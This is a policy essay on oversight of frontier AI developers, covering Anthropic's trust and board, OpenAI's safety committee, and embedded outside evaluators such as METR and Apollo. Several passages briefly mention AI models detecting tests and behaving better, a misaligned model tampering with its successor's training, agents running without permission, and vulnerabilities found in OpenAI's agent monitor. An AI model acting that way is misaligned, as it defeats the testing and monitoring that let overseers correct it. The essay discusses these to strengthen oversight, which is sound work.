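Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of share, Class T, that has no economic value but lets the trust elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the trust the company's main innovation and these shares the trust's foundation. The number of board seats the trust could fill rose in stages. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees then made up a majority of directors.

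According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust filled four of the board's seven seats before the company went public. Holders of common stock filled two, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock filled the last. The trust lost its majority in May, when Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned and left the board with three directors from the trust and three others. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

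The seat was still empty in late October, so for about five months the executive whom the board supervises potentially held a casting vote. There is no public sign of a tied vote, and directors don't have to side with whoever appointed them. But only the trustees could fill the seat, and nobody could make them act sooner. It would help to set a deadline and let the remaining independent directors choose someone if the trustees missed it.

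The trust can't itself stop the release of a model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. The charter that loops examined gave it a weaker power, requiring Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trust's directors could oppose them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement also denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

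The trust's influence on safety therefore depends on which decisions reach the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide on risky releases. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both to the board.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

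Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Through a jointly owned company, its seven co-founders received a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Issuing more ordinary shares doesn't reduce that percentage. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders.

The founders' share also normally lets them choose the three directors whose seats the trust doesn't control. Investors chose one of those three until the company went public, when that seat passed to the founders.

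The new rules also limit the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust chooses someone for this seat or removes that director without cause, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and refer it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust freely chooses three directors and the founders normally choose three, so the designated director can decide which group has a majority.

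Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the company's nominating committee, which can resist the trust. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires independent directors on such committees but exempts "controlled companies". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most board seats. The trust's own power therefore allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

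Employees may be good judges of a disputed director, since they know more about the models than almost anyone outside the company. But many own shares, and all depend on Anthropic for their pay. A secret ballot would at least protect those who wanted to side with the trust against their managers.

The founders' control is temporary. When most of them have left, the Class F share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic until that change and can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He expects the trust to run the company afterward.

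### Who can end the trust

Under Anthropic's original rules, most changes to the trust would need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other shareholders. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees' agreement, and the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. Anthropic justified this override by calling the trust an experiment that it was unlikely to get right at the first attempt.

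Critics thought this exception could defeat the trust's purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported some of the voting thresholds in the company's charter. In the early years, one way to change the trust required majorities of both the founders' voting shares and an early class of investors' shares, among other conditions.

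By October 2026 the amended charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, so loops inferred that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement. That agreement was not public, so outsiders could not judge the trust's formal independence, let alone its actual independence. By contrast, anyone can read a fiscal council's founding law, even if the law is weak.

The founders' 50.1 percent could both protect the trust and endanger it. Suppose, for illustration, that two-thirds of general shareholder votes could end the trust. The other shareholders have only 49.9 percent, so they could not end it without the founders. The founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of everyone else's votes. The trust would then be safe from impatient investors but much less safe from founders who had changed their minds. The public probably needs more protection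 from the founders, because they run the company.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it had too little support among the people the company depended on to make the decision last. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

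In May 2024 OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee. Its members included the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left in September, after the committee's first review of the company's safety practices, and it became a committee of directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Managers would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

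At this stage OpenAI could have taken the committee's powers away again. That became harder in October 2025, when the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under the control of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the plan on certain conditions:

- The foundation appoints all the directors of the commercial company and can remove them.
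- The committee belongs to the foundation. It can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the commercial company, but can observe its board meetings.
- When commercial directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns.

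These conditions go further than most rules for government panels. The EU's scientific panel, for example, can only ask the AI Office to consider acting. The chair also attends board meetings, so he regularly receives information without having to know which documents to request.

But the people who hold these powers are less separate from the business than the conditions suggest. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also owns 26 percent of the company. If halting a release took $50 billion off the company's value, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work, so even a director with no shares might hesitate to halt one.

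Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer of the commercial board. He was working at the US government's AI centre as recently as July. His appointment gave OpenAI the kind of expert that Anthropic's trust now lacks. But the judgements of three organisations are less independent of one another than they appear when the same person has helped to oversee AI developers from all three.

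An internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee finds a reason to intervene, using information that comes largely from management. The committee would be in a stronger position if the most dangerous class of models needed its consent before release, because managers would then have to convince it.

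There is no well-documented case of the committee halting a release. In an interview soon after the 2025 agreement, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee never needed its power, used it quietly or was reluctant to use it. The committee could publish how many releases it reviews, delays and halts each year without revealing any secrets about the models.

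| Rule | Google's council | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Google | Sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Foundation's board |
| Eligibility | No published criteria | No shares in Anthropic; independent of managers and investors | Directors; the chair can't be on the commercial board |
| Term and removal | To the end of 2019, unprotected | One year, renewable by fellow trustees | No protection from the foundation's board |
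| Main power | Advice | Elects four of seven directors | Can halt a release |
| Information | What Google chose to present | Notice of certain major actions | Management briefings; chair observes the commercial board |
| Changing the rules | Google alone | Trustees with the board or shareholders; founders and employees may be able to overrule them | OpenAI, within its agreement with two attorneys general |

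### How companies' written rules score on oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI have unusually elaborate oversight arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, December 2025) examines the commitments twelve companies made in their published plans for managing catastrophic risks.

The assessment scores each plan against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern these processes. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

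Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for governance, which includes audits and board oversight, was 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company with those scores would get 75 percent on governance, compared with 39 percent on analysing risks. Companies could therefore greatly improve their oversight by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

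Few of the twelve companies had a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent on this criterion, three companies scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight scored zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many plans also left it unclear who could veto a decision and used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development.

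These figures measure written promises, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may behave differently and that scoring involves judgement. A company with a strong but undocumented safety culture would score lower than one that wrote an impressive plan and ignored it. Comparing AI companies with nuclear operators, which have had decades to develop their rules, also makes low scores likely. The scores still matter, because no one can enforce a promise that is too vague to score.

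### Knowledge and speed against control of the rules

The best argument for company bodies is that they can know more and act sooner. OpenAI's committee can learn about a dangerous test result before a model is released and stop the release the same day. The EU's panel might not hear about the result, and if it did, it would need 31 votes and then have to wait for the AI Office. Developers may speak more freely to directors, who have a legal duty to protect the company's secrets, than to a panel that publishes its findings. A company can also correct a mistake in its rules without waiting for a legislature.

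The objection is that a company can change good rules just as easily. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments without a clear justification. They add that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. This is most likely to matter when a commitment becomes expensive to keep.

The law currently adds only a modest deterrent. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published plans, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

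The agreement with the attorneys general is a more promising restraint, because OpenAI can't rewrite it alone. OpenAI could still seek changes, and one critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so to make its shares easier to sell to the public. But two state officials would have to agree, and both would have to answer to voters if a weaker committee later approved a disastrous release. Anthropic could give its trust similar protection by agreeing with a public authority not to weaken it without that authority's consent. Because this would reduce the company's flexibility while the trust is still an experiment, the agreement could be limited to a few basics, such as the number of directors the trust elects and the grounds for ending it.

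Even with that protection, these bodies would do little to inform the public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company publishes, ends with two pages of commentary from the trust. OpenAI's committee keeps its proceedings confidential. Both may well influence decisions in private, as a board's advisers do, but a legislator who wants to know whether a model is safe can't rely on advice that nobody outside the company has seen.

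## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The boards and trusts of AI companies keep most of what they learn to themselves. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and see much of what its employees see, should in principle tell the public more. They can't stop a release, so their influence depends on whether people believe them. But few advisers work so close to the organisation they judge, which may make them harder to believe.

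Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes his promise of "ongoing, employee-like access" for people who would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. His example of a suitable evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Amodei compared the plan with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

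According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a looser pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Why testing finished models comes too late

Until recently, outside testers usually received a model in its final form, shortly before release. Some had more than 20 working days to test it, others less than a week. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why this is not enough in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026):

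- Developers use new models internally, often long before they release them. A misaligned model could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company as well as the model. Outsiders who test only the model can't tell whether the company monitors all its internal uses or how its staff respond to a warning sign.
- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave better than they otherwise would.

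Apollo adds that tests of the final model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

Evaluators working inside a company can find problems that testing a finished model would not reveal. For example, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

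When a model can recognise that it is being tested, even an evaluator working inside the company needs to study the model's internal workings or the records of its behaviour during training. Apollo Research (2026) asks for this access.

METR has tried assessing a company as a whole. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the AI agents that developers used internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly instead of tying it to product launches, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny by not releasing a powerful model.

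Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can add specialist knowledge of how models come to deceive people, which one team can build up by working with several developers. Outsiders can also study secret material and publish only their conclusion. This arrangement works only if many developers take part, because an evaluator working with one company has nothing to compare it with. Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders feasibly could. It does this work for a living, so it gains if developers accept its argument.

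### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants evaluators to study this material and share their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

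OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets access to the resources its assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

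The table compares the METR arrangement with Apollo Research's, whose terms Apollo has described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on social media.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Limited to what the assessment needs |
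| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Two public reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR could say in its November study whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. Anthropic may still be able to redact it, because a company can let an evaluator publish a conclusion while removing the evidence for it.

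Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The main difference is that Altman promised access to whatever a senior employee could see, while the terms give access to whatever an assignment requires. Evaluators working under these terms have to agree in advance what they are looking for, so they are less likely to find a problem nobody expected. But a narrower assignment is easier to finish in four months and exposes fewer secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

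METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator should not have to judge a company that might buy it.

No law requires either company to keep its evaluators. Apollo's assignment has an end date, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can remove METR at any time. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but that requirement doesn't oblige developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

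### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its first large study under close access on 5 November. It had started work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, so the study was a more thorough test of the redaction rules than of the new access terms.

METR studied how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Its staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR contributed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. Apollo's six evaluators will do nearly four times as much work at OpenAI if they are all full time.

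Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not surprise them. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

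Through close access, METR learned things it could not have learned from outside. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the document Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was not false, but only someone who had seen both versions could tell how much it left out.

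METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic could decline individual requests for access, though Brinsa writes that METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no reason to think Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a host that can cancel part of an assessment has a good deal of control over it, even if it never changes the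 wording.

### Redacted evidence and a request from Parliament

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed what it had to leave out and acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

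Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help others do the same, and a safety evaluator would not want that. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

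On 27 November Liam Byrne wrote to Anthropic as chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to ask the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this made it hard for others to verify the work, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was continuing to assess. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

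The company's agreement is weak confirmation because the company decides what everyone else can see. The committee can't tell whether the hidden evidence strongly supports a doubling or would support a much smaller increase equally well. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) gives a further reason to publish evidence. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in her own name, before the study came out. She argued that it was premature to talk of "auditing" because there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Other researchers can't improve methods they aren't allowed to see. Keeping an accountant's working papers private is less of a problem, since other accountants know roughly what must be in them.

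Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the same material and publish whether it reaches the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute could do this for Parliament, since it already works with the company and knows how to keep secrets. Redactions could also expire. If Anthropic's research is moving as fast as METR thinks, many details that would help a competitor in late 2026 will probably be of little use to one by the end of 2027. Outsiders could still use them to check whether METR had been right.

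### How close METR is to the people it assesses

Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors. An auditor would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated someone they were auditing.

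The objection about money is more complicated. Free tokens are worth a lot, even if METR uses them only for research. Gyges also traces METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

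These ties differ in strength. A grant that reaches METR through RAND gives the original donors little control over what METR writes, and Gyges admits having no proof that they meant it for METR. As with the UN panel's funders, a donor may own shares in a developer and still want someone to watch it closely. Friendships are harder to dismiss because they affect judgement without anyone applying pressure, and METR can't avoid them by changing its funders.

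METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain. In the Anthropic study, it reported that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR was right to disclose this, but taking the person off the study when the job talks began would have been safer.

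Outside evaluators have a better record than one would expect if friendship decided everything. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the company's reliance on a small staff survey, which it said provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR told readers how much of its evidence was missing. It also admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is the danger Gyges describes.

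METR's small size is another problem. It has told journalists it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. But it has raised about $71 million in commitments within six months, so it can afford to hire more people if it can find them. It could probably also pay for much of the computing it now accepts as a gift. That would end its most easily avoidable tie to developers, though it would still depend on them for access to unreleased models.

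An evaluator with no friends in the industry would have had trouble conducting the 15 interviews or understanding the answers. So few people can do this work that a ban on social ties would probably exclude all of them. Declaring those ties and getting a second opinion from a more distant reviewer look more practical. Evaluators' roles can also overlap quickly. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo and sits on the EU's scientific panel, which helped write questions for OpenAI in October. In November, Apollo agreed to work at OpenAI. He should presumably now stand aside when the panel discusses OpenAI, but the panel would then lose a member who knows a great deal about the subject.

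### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

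The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with them. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, even to a well-meaning recipient. But whichever account is true, employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will tend to say less. The next person METR interviews at OpenAI may well be more guarded because of what happened to Korbak.

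Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule helps prevent one engineer's misunderstanding from becoming a public finding, but it works badly for things that only employees know, such as whether managers dismissed a warning. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the November conditions unacceptable.

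OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone for a truthful answer within those limits. An employee accused of exceeding them should be able to appeal to someone outside management, perhaps the Safety and Security Committee. Written limits would also protect OpenAI, since it could point to the specific rule an employee had broken.

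### How bank examiners differ

Amodei's comparison with banking is useful mainly for the differences it reveals. Large American banks have had government examiners working on their premises for decades.

| | Resident bank examiner in the United States | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Public regulator | Nonprofit |
| Source of money | Often compulsory fees from banks | Donors, plus free tokens from developers |
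| Who can end the work | The regulator | METR or Anthropic |
| Powers | Can demand records, order changes and impose penalties | Can ask, assess and publish |
| Results | Ratings stay confidential | Conclusions are public, but Anthropic can redact evidence |

Industry money is not the essential difference between bank supervision and METR's work, because banks pay for much of their own supervision. But a bank can't withhold its fees or remove the examiner after a bad report, while Anthropic can end METR's access. Secrecy also matters less in banking, because an examiner who finds a dangerous weakness can order the bank to fix it even if the public never hears about it. METR relies entirely on publication, so a redaction takes away part of its only power.

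Even with these powers, examiners can become too friendly with banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. It drew on interviews at one institution, so it can't show how common the problem was, but it suggests that legal authority and a secure salary don't protect examiners from being influenced by the bank staff they work alongside every day.

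Regulators try to limit this by moving lead examiners to another bank after some years. There is little direct evidence on how well that works, but research on a different kind of rotation helps. Many American banks with state charters alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the same banks received from each, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. It found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. It linked the gap to the greater weight state examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources.

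For AI, this suggests rotating organisations as well as people. If METR replaced all six of its staff at Anthropic, the new team would have the same managers, funders and ideas about which risks matter. If Apollo took over for a year, readers could learn something about both evaluators from any large difference between their findings. The drawback is that Apollo would have to learn how Anthropic works, and Anthropic's engineers would have to explain it again.

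### Five conditions from the evaluators

In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions amount to the following:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to their findings.
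2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another and with employees.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and the process has a time limit.
4. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators know that their funding will continue.
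5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Signatories included the prominent AI academics Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also staff of METR and Transluce, who would work under these conditions and benefit from them.

Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to meeting the fifth condition. OpenAI does better on the second because it has four assessors, but they examine different things and so may have few chances to disagree. Neither company's terms clearly meet the third. Anthropic's right in the November study covered any non-public information, which is much broader than a list of critical interests. The fourth is the hardest to meet by agreement alone, because a company can retaliate by not renewing an arrangement, without admitting that this is the reason.

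The first condition could exclude more firms than it seems to. Accenture, for example, is a large consulting company with many reasons to want business from AI developers and their customers. Big firms can supply the staff that METR lacks, but they also tend to have the commercial ties that the letter rules out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions, and the Forum's list doesn't guarantee that evaluators will have either the resources or the influence they need.

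### A body that licenses evaluators

Under every current arrangement, the developer chooses who assesses it. Several laws and bills would at least limit the choice to approved organisations. Kalkar and colleagues describe a model in which independent verification organisations check whether an AI system meets set requirements. A separate body, which can be part of a government agency or stand alone, decides which organisations qualify and whether they stay qualified. It does not evaluate AI systems itself.

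California asks candidates for its scheme to show expertise, independence and documented methods. Connecticut has begun a pilot with up to five organisations. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would go much further, requiring large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

A licensing body could make it harder for a developer to choose a sympathetic but unqualified evaluator. It could also refuse to license anyone who let a developer edit their conclusions, so evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate that protection individually. Unlike evaluators, it doesn't need access to any company, so it could keep more distance from developers and criticise them without fear of losing future projects.

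The licensing body would then become the obvious target for pressure. A government that disliked an evaluator's findings could press it to withdraw the evaluator's licence. The Commerce Department's AI centre went through several leaders in 2026 and had to pause public reports, so it is a doubtful choice to issue licences. Members of a licensing body need protected tenure at least as much as the evaluators do, and an evaluator who loses a licence should be able to appeal.

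Kalkar and colleagues also worry about embedding evaluators in AI companies. They think that if evaluation on developers' terms becomes normal, it will serve developers more than the organisations and people who use AI. A model might pass every test for catastrophic risk and still be a poor tool for screening job applicants. They want lawmakers rather than evaluators to decide which risks need independent verification. Cotra's objection applies to licensing too, because a licence certifies that someone can use sound methods, and few exist for loss of control. An early licensing scheme should probably focus on independence and honesty about uncertainty, which are easier to check.

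### Pooled funding

Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, and someone else allocates the money and selects the evaluators. An evaluator that writes a harsh report about one developer then doesn't lose that developer's fee.

How well a shared fund protects evaluators depends on whether contributions are voluntary. Suppose five developers each supply a fifth of the fund. If one withdraws over a finding it dislikes, the evaluators lose 20 percent of their income instead of all of it. But if all five dislike the same finding, they can threaten to withdraw the whole amount. A compulsory levy removes both threats but leaves the evaluators dependent on the legislature that set it.

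The sums are small for developers. Anthropic's revenue is equivalent to about $67 billion a year, based on Mowshowitz's figure for the third quarter of 2026. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $67 million from Anthropic alone, almost as much as the commitments METR announced in August. The money would let evaluators offer better salaries, which matters when the company they work inside is also hiring.

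METR's present system of donations, though, needs no legislation and lets METR turn down any donor it considers too close to a developer. The manager of a pooled fund could be captured or choose badly, which would hurt every evaluator at once. Evaluators may do best to keep some donations of their own alongside money from the pool. Either way, whoever allocates the fund shouldn't be able to make funding depend on particular findings.

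### Terms and cooling-off periods for evaluators

A posting inside a developer should last long enough for the evaluator to learn the job. If a new arrival needs a month to learn a company's systems, that month takes up a quarter of a four-month posting but only about 4 percent of a two-year one. With two-year postings, a team of six could replace two people every eight months. The average member would have served a year, and at least four members would always have eight months' experience or more. Two years is also short enough that few people would start to see the developer as their employer. Embedded evaluators work with the newest models every day, unlike members of a panel that meets a few times a year, so their technical knowledge is unlikely to become outdated.

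As with panel members, future jobs probably need stricter rules than past ones. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before they take paid work with a bank they recently examined. A similar rule for AI evaluators would have stopped the METR team member from accepting Anthropic's offer straight away. It would also deter some good candidates, because a year is a long time in this field and nonprofits pay less than developers. The pool could pay evaluators' salaries while they wait, an expense well worth bearing to keep the public from doubting a whole assessment.

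Fixed terms give evaluators little protection if the developer can cancel them. An agreement could let the developer exclude an individual evaluator only for stated reasons, such as a security breach, and require it to accept a replacement from the same organisation. If the developer ended the whole arrangement early, the evaluators could have the right to say publicly what they had examined, what they had still wanted to see, and what reason the developer gave. A licensing body could hear disputes and recognise only assessments done under such an agreement. Without a licensing body, the developer could still end the arrangement, but it would have to do so publicly.
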